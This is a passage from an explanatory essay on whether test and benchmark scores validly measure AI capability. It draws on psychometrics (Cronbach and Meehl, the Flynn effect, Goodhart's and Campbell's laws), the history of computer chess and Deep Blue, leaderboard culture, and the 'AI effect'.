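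They contrast this with two simpler cases. An employer who gives applicants a test with wooden blocks cares only whether the score predicts good work, and can check that directly. A teacher who sets a spelling test drawn from the year's word list is sampling what the pupils were meant to learn. The difficulty starts when the tester has no outside standard and wants the score to stand for something underlying it. They also reject Tolman's shortcut of defining hunger in his rats as hours since the last meal. A theorist interested in hunger as a bodily need will not accept this definition, because it ignores how much energy the animal has used.

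Their worked example is a questionnaire, test X, that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. To defend the correlation as a prediction about sweaty palms, the experimenters need only state how they got it. The claim that test X measures anxiety needs more evidence, because the test might measure academic ambition instead. The researcher therefore looks for results that would distinguish the two. In the example, X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are, and at 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt the students' thinking. It has almost no correlation with career goals or social class. Of the two explanations, only anxiety fits the whole pattern. No single result settles the matter, and a poor correlation is ambiguous because the fault could lie in either test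 or in the idea of the construct itself.

Cronbach and Meehl accept that a test can become more trustworthy than the standard it was first checked against. People first judged temperature by touch. They came to trust the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with touch, then found it so much more regular that they now believe it over their own hands. Similarly, psychologists first valued Binet's scale because it agreed with teachers. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers called the child stupid, psychologists looked for what was wrong with the child's study habits or the teachers' judgment. By then, though, physics supported the thermometer, while the theory behind IQ was much weaker.

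AI researchers should not expect to borrow a finished method from this history. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists ever did what Cronbach and Meehl asked, so nobody knows the construct validity of many popular measures. Cronbach and Meehl also defined a construct as an attribute "of people", which leaves out AI systems, a limit that was invisible in 1955.

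### From people to machines

Defenders of mental tests can reply, without any theory of the mind, that the scores predict outcomes in life. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) lists longevity, health, job performance and academic success. The strength of these predictions is disputed. For job performance, a well-known 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation with tests of general mental ability at 0.51, while in 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues, who corrected the data differently, got 0.31. Either correlation would be useful to an employer with a hundred applicants and little else to go on.

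Suppose an exam and later job performance correlate at 0.5 among people, and both follow a bell curve. Someone at the 90th percentile on the exam is 1.28 standard deviations above average (the standard deviation is the usual measure of spread). Multiplying by 0.5 gives a prediction of 0.64 standard deviations above average on the job, or about the 74th percentile. The prediction is lower than the exam result because some of what helps in an exam doesn't help at work. Actual job performance would also vary widely around the prediction, with about two in three such people falling between the 41st and 93rd percentiles.

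If a machine also scores at the 90th percentile, the same arithmetic gives 74, but the 0.5 correlation was measured in people. People's exam results and job performance are correlated because much the same things produce both, such as years of study in the subject, an ability to learn and a willingness to work. A machine can reach the same score differently, because its training included far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and may have included thousands of similar questions. We can't infer from the human correlation whether it can also follow a case for six months or notice that a client is hiding something.

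The machine may still do much better than the 74th percentile, since it works quickly and never gets tired, but the human figure doesn't predict whether it will do better or worse. A pocket calculator makes the error easy to see. Suppose that fast arithmetic correlates at 0.5 with general mathematical ability among schoolchildren. A calculator is at least five standard deviations faster than the average child, so the formula puts its general mathematical ability at least 2.5 standard deviations above average, ahead of 99% of the children.

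Brigham had made the same kind of mistake in the other direction. He took whatever link there was between Alpha scores and ability among men who grew up speaking English, applied it to men who had not, and so underrated them. Cronbach and Meehl hold that a predictive correlation is complete only with a statement of the conditions and sample in which it was measured. Following that rule would have prevented his mistake.

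A defender of AI exams can fairly answer that researchers should measure the correlation across AI models. If models that do better on the exam also do better at the work, the score predicts something about a model whatever goes on inside it. Researchers should measure this, but AI models are an awkward population to measure it in. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* points out that they are not independent draws like people in a survey. Developers build each model to improve on the last, train most of them on overlapping text from the internet, and know which benchmarks they will have to report. A correlation among this year's models could easily disappear next year if developers change how they train them.

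### Scores that rise faster than the ability

Human test scores have also risen, though more slowly. In the 1980s James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, noticed that successive generations were scoring higher on IQ tests. Test publishers had unintentionally hidden the rise by resetting the average to 100 with every new edition. Measured against a fixed standard, Americans gained about three points a decade between 1932 and 1978. Dutch conscripts gained about 20 points between 1952 and 1982 on a test made up entirely of abstract patterns.

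With a gain of 20 points and an unchanged spread, about a quarter of young Dutchmen in 1982 would have scored above 130 by the 1952 standard, a level only about 2% reached in 1952. If those points were intelligence, invention and scholarship should have flourished. Flynn looked for signs of this and found none. He concluded that the tests measured something with only a weak causal link to intelligence. That may be too strong, because better schooling and nutrition probably did improve some abilities. Psychologists still argue about how much of the gain was real. But the gains were far larger on abstract puzzles than on vocabulary or arithmetic, which is hard to explain as a rise in one general ability. In 2004 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reanalysed several data sets and found that scores from different decades did not relate to the underlying abilities in the same way.

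A test can therefore accurately rank people who take it in the same year and still mislead anyone who compares scores from different years. Most statements about AI progress are comparisons between years, and AI models change far more in one year than Dutch conscripts did in three decades.

Nobody had trained the conscripts for the test, but a further problem arises when a score decides something people care about. Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody relies on it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, and the popular version about measures that become targets is a later paraphrase. At about the same time, the American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated a similar law for social statistics, adding that relying on a statistic in this way also damages the process it was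 meant to monitor.

One of Campbell's examples was a scheme in Texarkana where private contractors taught struggling pupils and earned more if test scores went up. Scores rose, but it then came out that the contractors had been teaching the answers to questions on the test. The payments made unreliable a test that had been a fair sign of what pupils knew under ordinary teaching. Binet had anticipated this problem in 1905, when he wrote that some parents would teach their children to fake a mental disability once a place in a special institution brought free board and lodging.

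Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, argue that AI systems make this old problem worse. Training can make a model familiar with a benchmark's questions, and it can also produce the outward signs of a quality without the quality itself. A model may write "I may be wrong" and still be badly calibrated, meaning its stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right. Coached children do this too, but they have limited hours to practise. The usual defence is to reword the questions or write similar new ones, as *A Definition of AGI* recommends, and see whether the score drops.

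### Human test theory applied to AI

In that paper, a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety made the most direct attempt so far to bring mental testing back into AI. The team adopted the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which came out of a century of statistical analysis of people's test scores and which most major individual IQ tests now follow. The theory puts *g* at the top, broad abilities such as memory and reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. The team took ten broad abilities from the theory and gave each a weight of 10%. The scores date from October 2025 and cover two models that OpenAI has since surpassed.

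| Ability (maximum 10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. A person with that profile would be considered a neurological case. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that these abilities depend on one another in people, and a severe deficit in one usually impairs the rest. Some people do have uneven profiles, such as a girl in Binet's care whose memory was much better than his own but who lacked judgment. Such profiles are unusual enough that an overall IQ describes most people tolerably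 well. They are normal for AI models, so a total score hides more about a model than about a person.

The total also depends heavily on how the points are combined. Simple addition lets a strength in one ability make up completely for a weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* recalculates the score over a range of rules, including some that allow much less of such compensation, and GPT-5's score drops from 57% to about 24%. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together, GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make the total zero. None of these rules is the correct one. *A Definition of AGI* concedes that equal weights are one choice among many, and that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would still have a sort of amnesia. It recommends publishing the whole profile of scores beside the total.

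*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the framework for naming exactly whom it compares machines with, but calls for the choice of weights and adapted tasks to be made explicit. The theory's founders never made those choices, so its prestige does not justify them. The framework is also unclear about whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when someone prompts it.

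A more basic objection concerns construct validity. Psychologists arrived at the ten abilities by studying how people differ from one another. If machines differ from one another in other ways, "working memory" may name a real attribute of people but only a convenient group of tasks for machines. A defender can appeal instead to what Cronbach and Meehl call content validity, as in the example of the teacher's spelling list. The framework is then a list of things that well-educated adults can do, and the score shows how many of them a machine can do, with no claim about what is inside the machine. But the score then predicts nothing beyond the list, which Hendrycks and colleagues seem to accept when they say that it does not directly predict automation.

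### Is there a general factor in AI scores?

Drawing broader conclusions from a score would be easier if AI models had a general factor of their own, and statistically they do. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 language models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in their scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, far above the usual human figure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that a single number per model predicts scores on most benchmarks well. It also cites a related analysis in which the next most important dimension was "Claudiness", the tendency of Anthropic's Claude models at the time to be strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics.

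Thomson's objection applies more strongly to AI models than it did to schoolchildren, because there are obvious reasons why all the models' scores would rise together. Among children aged four to fourteen, shoe size correlates well with vocabulary, since both grow with age. For AI models, size and release date play the role of age. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) argues that the dominant factor in benchmark scores is largely a stand-in for a model's number of parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. Parameter counts for most leading models are secret, so *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used release dates instead, with scores from a public leaderboard from July 2026. The main analysis covered the 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that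 the benchmarks shared, and about half of the differences between models on that factor were associated with release date.

Removing the effect of the date lowered the factor's share by about 15 percentage points, leaving much of it intact. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a similar adjustment lowered the share from 90% to 77%. Some of the improvement that comes with date or size is also real. Newer models are better partly because their makers have found better methods, and Zhu says plainly that the part that varies with date contains real progress. The evidence supports a general factor as a summary of how models differ, but it leaves open whether the factor reflects one capacity or a set of separate skills that all improve with more computing power and data.

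The general factor may also be weakening. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* finds that, on four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released in the year to March 2024 and only 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards, when companies began to specialise some models in step-by-step reasoning. But that comparison uses only eight models from the first period and four from the second. The general factor is still strong in Zhu's much larger sample from 2026, although three factors predicted a model's score on a benchmark left out of the analysis slightly better than one did, at least with the best-performing statistical methods.

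Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose dropping the search for an inner intelligence. They plot models' scores on two versions of ARC-AGI against ratings by ordinary users on LMArena, and find that the models that do best on ARC-AGI are often not the best on LMArena. They would instead measure generality, which they define as average performance over a wide range of tasks, with attention to whether a model fails on easy tasks or only on hard ones. This avoids any claim about hidden traits, but somebody must still choose the tasks and how much each one counts, which is the same difficulty as with the weights in *A Definition of AGI*.

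Even if a general factor lies behind most benchmark scores, that does not show that each benchmark measures the ability it is named after. In 1959 Campbell, who also formulated the law about corrupted statistics, proposed two checks with Donald Fiske. Tests of the same attribute should agree with one another, and they should agree less with tests of other attributes. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied both checks to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. For abilities such as reasoning and knowledge, two benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models no more similarly than two with different labels. A single general factor behind most of the scores would produce this result, but the result also means that a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is weak evidence of reasoning in particular. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format, such as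 multiple choice, agreed more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same ability.

Safety benchmarks failed the other check, because scores on benchmarks with the same label often correlated only weakly, perhaps because their makers had different things in mind. Models' accuracy on BBQ, which is supposed to measure social bias, correlated more strongly with their scores on reasoning benchmarks than on other tests of bias. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ is often the only bias benchmark companies report when they release a commercial model.

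## The case that milestones last because they are convenient, from the history of computer chess

BBQ may stay in those release announcements largely out of habit. Once several companies have published a score on it, the next company needs one too, if only so that customers can compare. Similarly, some historians and sociologists think AI's famous milestones last because they are convenient and each use makes the next one easier.

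Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, begins with Alexander Kronrod, a Soviet mathematician who in 1965 had to explain why he was spending a physics institute's expensive computer time on long-distance chess. Kronrod answered that chess was the drosophila of AI. Geneticists like drosophila, the fruit fly, because a thousand fit in a bottle and breed a new generation in two weeks. McCarthy (1990), in *Chess as the Drosophila of AI*, dates the remark to "probably" 1966, during a year-long telegraph match between Stanford and Kronrod's institute in Moscow. In an earlier note, *Chess as the Drosophila of artificial intelligence* (1982), McCarthy took it to mean that chess was a proper place to do much of the experimenting on intelligent machines. The physicists were not persuaded, and by Ensmenger's account their complaints eventually led to Kronrod losing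 the directorship.

Ensmenger, a historian of computing, takes the comparison between chess and the fruit fly further than Kronrod did. Because the fly thrived in laboratories and suited research on heredity, that field flourished while the study of embryos fell behind. Ensmenger thinks chess steered AI in a similar way.

### Why chess and not another game

Early researchers said they chose chess for its structure, but Ensmenger argues that they favored it over other games because of what people had built around it over the previous century or more. Claude Shannon, who published the first article on programming a computer to play chess, wrote in 1950 that its moves and goal were sharply defined and that it was neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult. But checkers and Go also have exact rules, and researchers tried both.

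Chess had prestige. Europeans had long treated it as the summit of intellect, and the idea of a machine that played it had fascinated them since 1770, when Wolfgang von Kempelen built an automaton for the Empress Maria Theresa. The automaton toured for 84 years and, with a human player hidden inside, beat Napoleon and Benjamin Franklin. Ensmenger quotes a 1973 article in which Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, and the psychologist William Chase wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Checkers had no such prestige in the United States, and few people outside Asia played Go.

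Chess players also write their games down in a code, in which Be5 means that a bishop moves to the square e5. Programmers could use this code to give a computer master games, books of openings and endgame puzzles with known answers. Players who competed by post were already used to opponents they could not see, so playing a computer was a small change.

Ratings mattered at least as much. The US Chess Federation adopted the physicist Arpad Elo's rating system in the 1960s. It converts results into a number, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them. A program that entered a tournament could therefore earn a rating on the same scale as people's, and that rating could be compared from year to year. Researchers working on language or reasoning had no comparable measure. Tournaments also supplied referees, rules for disputes and an audience. In 1967 MacHack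 Six, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), became the first to beat a person in official tournament play.

Finally, the people who wrote programs liked chess. Turing and Shannon both played. IBM's early programmers included a US Open champion, and a 1965 article on recruitment advised employers to look for "the chess player, the solver of mathematical puzzles". People in that circle assumed that skill at chess went with general intelligence. They may have been partly right about people, but the same skill tells us little about a machine's general intelligence, because a machine can excel at one task and do nothing else, as a pocket calculator does.

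Chess matches were also a good public spectacle. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published an attack on AI research that mocked the chess programs of the day, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old. AI researchers arranged for Dreyfus, who had never claimed to be a strong player, to play the program MacHack, and he lost. A newsletter for AI researchers ran the story under a headline saying that a ten-year-old could beat the machine but the machine could beat Dreyfus. As the Computer History Museum points out in its account of chess and AI, the result did not answer his criticism that human thought depends on having a body and living in a culture. A program that could beat an amateur chess player was about equally likely whether or not he was right.

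The Fredkin Prize, set up in 1980, reflected the same idea of success. It offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion, and its terms did not specify how the program had to play.

### How a chess program chooses a move

A player in a typical position has about 38 legal moves, and a typical game lasts about 42 moves by each side, or 84 plies (a ply is one move by one player). That gives about 10¹³³ possible games of that length. A machine examining 200 million positions a second since the Big Bang would have examined about 10²⁶ positions. So a program has to stop partway and estimate who is winning, using an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position. A simple one counts a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, adds a bonus for pieces on good squares, and subtracts the opponent's total.

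The program then works backwards from those scores using a rule called minimax. Suppose it has two possible moves, A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each.

| Program's move | Scores after the opponent's replies | What the program can count on |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 or −1 | −1 |
| B | 2 or 1 | 1 |

Move A could lead to the best outcome, with the program ahead by the value of a knight, but the opponent will choose the reply that leaves the program a pawn down. After move B, the worst outcome is a lead of one pawn, so the program plays B. In a deeper tree, the program works back level by level to the current position, taking the lowest score where the opponent moves and the highest where it moves itself.

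The program can skip some of that work. If it has already examined B, a score of at least 1 is guaranteed. If it then finds that one reply to A is worth −1, it can drop A without examining the other reply, because the opponent can already make A worse than B. This shortcut, alpha-beta pruning, never changes the chosen move. Simon, Allen Newell and Clifford Shaw used it in a 1958 program, and several others, including McCarthy, seem to have found it at about the same time. According to the Computer History Museum, it can cut the effective number of choices at each ply from 38 to about 6.

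Even with pruning, a program cannot account for anything beyond the depth at which it stops searching. If the reply worth 2 in the table also lets the opponent win a queen on the following move, a program that stops at two plies will still score it as 2. Ensmenger gives the example of a position in which White can force a win in ten moves, but a program searching fewer than 20 plies will never find it. Programmers called this the horizon effect, and the simplest remedy was to search deeper.

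### Faster machines against cleverer programs

Shannon had described two ways of keeping the tree small. A Type A program examines all or nearly all lines of play to a fixed depth. A Type B program uses chess knowledge to choose a few promising lines and follows only those, as a strong human player does. Shannon much preferred Type B and expected any Type A program to be slow and weak, but the method his 1950 article worked out in detail was Type A, with minimax.

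Within about twenty years Type A had become the dominant approach. Human players look ahead only a move or two in most positions and rely on recognising patterns, but nobody knew how to program this reliably. A rule of thumb that discards bad-looking moves will also discard the occasional brilliant one, which the program then cannot find. Type A programs avoided this problem within the depth they searched. After Chess 4.0, a minimax program with alpha-beta pruning, won the first American computer championships in the early 1970s, developers almost completely abandoned the selective approach.

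Type A programs also improved whenever computers got faster. *A Short History of Computer Chess* puts early machines at about 500 positions a second. In the three minutes available for a tournament move, they could examine 90,000 positions, enough to look three plies ahead and play like a novice. Looking one ply further took about thirty times the speed. Alpha-beta pruning reduced that factor to about six, so a thirtyfold gain in speed then added nearly two plies. If computers double in speed every two years, a sixfold gain takes about five years, and the program becomes one ply stronger with no change to its code. Search depth rises with the logarithm of speed, although Ensmenger says that performance rose linearly with processing power. Because speed was growing exponentially, depth still increased steadily over time.

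That climb was valuable to a field that kept missing its own forecasts. When a critical British report led to cuts in AI funding in the 1970s, chess researchers could still show that their programs were beating stronger players than the year before. Minimax was also simple to write and robust. Peter Jennings fitted a chess program into 1,024 bytes of memory in 1976, and a version of it for home computers was the first software package of its kind to sell more than 50,000 copies. Thousands of hobbyists could adjust the evaluation function and test the result within a week.

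Ensmenger argues that all this made minimax almost impossible to abandon. A researcher who wanted to model human planning could in principle go back to Type B, but would lose tournaments, and chess programs earned their reputations in tournaments. By the 1980s, according to the Computer History Museum, chess had become a problem of computer design. Ken Thompson's Belle at Bell Labs, and HiTech and Deep Thought at Carnegie Mellon University, all relied on special-purpose chess hardware.

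### Deep Blue

In 1988, Deep Thought became the first computer to beat a grandmaster in a tournament. Its designers took the project to IBM, where it became Deep Blue. The 1997 version had 30 processors, each with 16 custom chips for generating moves and scoring positions, and examined 200 million positions a second. In three minutes it could examine 36 billion, enough to search between 13 and 14 plies ahead at six effective choices per ply. This fits the six to eight full moves that Ensmenger reports. Without alpha-beta pruning, the same machine would not have reached seven plies. Most of Deep Blue's software techniques were about twenty years old.

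Garry Kasparov, the world champion, had led the rankings for over a decade. After five games in New York in May 1997, he and IBM's computer had each won one and drawn three. On 11 May Kasparov made a mistake in the opening of the sixth game and resigned after 19 moves, losing the match 3½ to 2½. IBM received $700,000 and Kasparov $400,000. Newspapers treated his defeat as a turning point for humanity.

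The same machine and the same champion would have tied 3–3 if the last game had been a draw. The clear date that made this such a good milestone therefore came from one bad opening. Distillations' *Thinking Machines* links the mistake to Kasparov's state of mind. In the first game Deep Blue had made a baffling move, and Kasparov suspected either a human helper or real creativity. Murray Campbell, one of the engineers, later explained that a bug had kept the program from settling on a best move, so a safeguard had made it play one at random.

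IBM took Deep Blue apart soon after its 1997 match against Kasparov. It had played too few games to earn a rating, and outside researchers never got a full account of how it worked. Its builders did not call it intelligent, and said that in a fire Kasparov would be smart enough to leave the building while the machine would still sit there.

Canaan and Togelius (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, reviewed how researchers and reporters describe games between people and machines and concluded that there is no completely fair way to compare the two. But Deep Blue's win is weak evidence of wider ability mainly because of how the machine played, rather than because the match was unfair. Newell and Simon originally valued a chess program only as an attempt to simulate human thought, so it had to find good moves for the right reasons. Deep Blue found them in a different way. Its victory was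 almost no evidence (a likelihood ratio close to 1) that a machine could plan, learn or reason outside chess, because enough fast hardware could produce the win without any of those abilities.

In *Science* that year, McCarthy, who had once thought chess a central problem for AI, wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding racing fruit flies. There would be some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

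### From tournaments to leaderboards

Most AI researchers never wrote a chess program, but they ended up with a similar system of competition. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces how this happened, using 45 interviews, archives and a count of published papers. For about three decades the main funder of American AI was DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, which gave large grants to a few famous people and asked little in return. One history quoted in the paper describes programme managers judging the work by the atmosphere in the room and by how nervous the speaker looked. After grand promises failed and funding dried up in the late 1980s, DARPA set a narrow task, transcribing speech, and awarded money to whichever team got the most words right on recordings it had not seen before.

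DARPA's officials could now tell whether they were getting anything for their money. Researchers disliked the testing at first, and one compared it to being back in first grade. But Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, describe laboratories that soon tested their own systems every hour, and some that joined the competitions without DARPA funding. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) attributes the spread of this kind of testing to DARPA's authority and resources. That favours the convenience view, since a funder that needs to compare bids will like a single number whatever it measures.

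The choice of a particular test as the standard can be even more accidental. Orr and Kang describe a set of handwritten characters that W. H. Highleyman and a colleague at Bell Labs collected around 1960 from 50 people, each of whom wrote out the alphabet and ten digits. Other laboratories asked for copies, and Highleyman posted the set to anyone who paid for copying and shipping. He warned that it was an unintended, incomplete and temporary standard and that a proper one should be much better thought out. Researchers used it as the standard anyway because it was available. Teams still pick a dataset because it is available, and when their paper does well, later teams must use the same dataset to show that they have beaten its results. Orr and Kang cite a finding that over 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from other fields.

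The Netflix Prize, launched in 2006, offered $1 million to anybody who could predict Netflix customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than the company's own system did. Netflix, which then rented DVDs by post, released 100 million ratings, and about 40,000 teams entered. A public leaderboard showed every team's progress. The winning entry in 2009 combined 104 algorithms, but Netflix never used it because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. By then the company was also streaming films and could see what people watched and when they stopped watching, so the star ratings that teams had competed to predict mattered much less.

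Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, offers two hypotheses about why researchers stay attached to benchmarks. One is that a shared ranking lets them set aside AI's long history of bitter quarrels over theory and compete. The quick feedback is also pleasant, and Mark Liberman, a linguist who has written much of this history, called the cycle of training and testing an "addictive" gambling game. The other is that benchmarks fix attention on the present. "State of the art" means whichever model is on top today, and when scores approach the maximum, someone makes a harder test so that scores have room to rise again. Campolo presents both hypotheses as sketches for others to test.

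Koch and Peterson go further and argue that benchmark scores determined which research programme came to dominate, much as tournament results had for minimax. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition with an error rate more than ten percentage points below its rivals'. Its design was close to one from 1989, but running it on graphics chips let its makers go from about 10,000 adjustable parameters to 60 million. Neural networks, like minimax, improved with more computing power. Ranking models by accuracy rewarded that improvement but gave no credit for being easy to explain or learning from few examples. Researchers who wanted to publish therefore had good reason to start from the top-scoring model and improve it a little. In Koch and Peterson's sample of 90,000 papers, work on neural networks rose sharply after 2013 while work on other methods stayed about level.

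Companies now use the tables in public. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) examined the benchmarks that developers highlight when they release a model, and found that many are presented as measuring general knowledge or reasoning but mostly test science and mathematics. The paper describes the highlighted benchmarks as "flexible narrative devices" that serve market positioning ahead of science. Orr and Kang similarly argue that exams written for people are useful to companies largely because they turn a product into a spectacle. A mathematics problem suits this purpose well because it has one right answer and sounds hard.

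### What convenience buys

Convenience cannot fully explain why a milestone lasts. Noughts and crosses is easier to stage than chess, yet few people remember the first machine to play it perfectly. Chess lasted because it was also hard. Once machines had mastered it, Ensmenger writes, they kept improving and "increasingly no one much cared". The fame of chess was therefore some evidence of its difficulty, since for decades nobody could build a machine that mastered it, but it did not show whether success required a wider ability.

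A better reply is that an easily scored task lets researchers find out when they are wrong. This happened almost immediately with Highleyman's handwriting set. Another team had reported that its method recognised 78.4% of characters, but on the shared set it recognised only 19.6%. DARPA's first speech contest, in 1987, compared a system built on linguistic rules with a statistical one that theorists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical system won narrowly, then by a wide margin the next year against a larger field. Years of argument had not settled which approach coped better with real speech. Everybody involved knew that word accuracy was a crude measure, but it was good enough to answer that question.

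The same defence applies to ImageNet. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that neural networks carried a stigma, and doubts that the field would have embraced them so soon, or perhaps even by now, without striking results on a test that everybody understood. The publicity for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because they worked despite having little theory behind them. Both accounts suggest that convenient tests do more than entertain. AlexNet's win and Deep Blue's both relied on hardware, but neural networks were later used to recognise speech, translate and write, while chess search was mostly confined to chess. A convenient test can favour a method that works on other problems or one that doesn't, and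 the scores alone don't show which.

Research on games eventually produced a method that worked for more than one game. Ensmenger wrote in 2011 that computer chess had not led to a second success, and that the best Go programs still played like strong amateurs. Go allows so many moves at each turn that minimax is ineffective. AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016, used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and improved by playing against itself. Its successor AlphaZero started in 2017 with only the rules and learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by self-play. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then the leading conventional chess program, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero was very nearly the selective Type B player that Shannon had wanted, except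 that it had learned for itself which lines to examine.

In 2024 DeepMind applied AlphaZero's learning method to proofs written in Lean, and the resulting system, AlphaProof, helped the company reach the standard of a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Lean suits this kind of training for the same reason that chess does. A computer can check at once, with very little computation, whether an attempt has succeeded, so a program can make millions of attempts and learn from each. The exact rules and clear results that are convenient for organisers and the press are also what a learning program needs. Machines may well therefore pass easily scored tests, as famous ones tend to be, years before they can do equally difficult work that nobody can score, such as advising a client or running a school.

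Accounts differ on how much other AI research chess displaced. Ensmenger argues that deep search came to dominate AI in the mid-twentieth century and overshadowed other problems and techniques. The Computer History Museum's account does not fit this claim well. Edward Feigenbaum at Stanford and others were building expert systems, which store specialists' knowledge as if-then rules, from the 1960s. In the 1980s that work supported a whole industry, while computer chess developed separately using custom chips. By the time Kasparov lost, chess was largely irrelevant to the rest of the field, apart from the publicity.

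Chess also contributed to psychology. Chase and Simon showed in 1973 that masters could rebuild a position from a real game after seeing it for a few seconds, but did hardly better than beginners when the pieces were placed at random, which suggests that experts store thousands of familiar patterns. Ensmenger is probably right that computer chess narrowed to a single technique, but testing the larger claim about AI as a whole requires a count of papers, grants or researchers over time. Koch and Peterson did this for neural networks, and even there, rival methods' share of a growing field fell without a large drop in the number of papers about them. Ensmenger's history of chess has no comparable figures.

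## The charge that the bar is raised after every pass, and the record of the imitation game

Claude Shannon anticipated the dispute over Deep Blue nearly half a century before the match. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), one reason he gave for starting with chess was that people generally believed skilful play required thinking. A machine that played well would therefore force them either "to admit the possibility of a mechanized thinking" or to narrow what they meant by "thinking". Many people in AI believe the public narrowed the meaning after Deep Blue won, and did so again after every later success.

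A month earlier, Shannon had made a more modest claim for chess. He wrote in *A Chess-Playing Machine* (*Scientific American*, 1950) that a match against a person would give "a clear measure" of a machine's ability "in this type of reasoning". He added that the machine would surely be thinking if judged by its outward behaviour and not its internal method.

Shannon's two options leave out a third, which is to keep the same idea of thinking but stop believing that good chess is a sign of it. To an observer this looks like narrowing the concept, because either way the person is no longer impressed by chess. But it is reasonable to stop relying on bad evidence, and doing so doesn't evade the question the way narrowing the concept to keep machines out does.

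### The AI effect

*The AI effect today* (2025) quotes the best-known version of the complaint, by Pamela McCorduck, who wrote an early history of AI. Whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, she wrote, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". The tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it is now called the AI effect.

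Larry Tesler, a computer scientist who helped invent cut and paste, made the same point in a line that Packt's *Always one step ahead* gives as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had printed it in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* with "AI" in place of "intelligence", which changes the claim. Packt's example is A* search, a method for finding the shortest route across a map. It was new AI research in the 1960s, but it is now an ordinary tool in video games and nobody calls it AI. That fits Hofstadter's version, which is about what people call a technology. It would support the other version only if somebody once thought that finding a route took intelligence and later denied it.

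Hofstadter is the most quoted example of such a change of mind. In the 1979 book he predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In February 1996, days after Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov but lost the match, he told *The New York Times* that he "used to think chess required thought" and now realised it didn't. He said Kasparov could still be a deep thinker, but a machine could play chess without deep thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

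Hofstadter had believed that nothing could play superb chess without general intelligence. Deep Blue came close, yet it plainly lacked general intelligence because it could do nothing except play chess. He gave up that belief without redefining thinking. He has also changed his mind in the machines' favour. In 2022 he mocked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, for its solemn answers to nonsense questions, and a year later he said that newer models had shaken some of his deepest beliefs.

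Recent versions of the complaint are more ambitious, because the tests are broader than chess. Béchard put the complaint in the title of an article in *Scientific American*. In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that existing models already meet reasonable standards for general intelligence, including Turing's. They think doubters ask for a breadth or perfection that no individual person has.

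These writers are right that people repeatedly decided that programs they had called intelligent were not intelligent after all. But we would expect this pattern whether the critics were prejudiced or the programs really were narrow. The checkers program, A* and Deep Blue were all narrow, and the critics were right about each of them. *The AI effect today* attributes the denials to an aversion to treating intelligence as a material, computational process. That may be so, but a bad motive would not make the critics' objection wrong.

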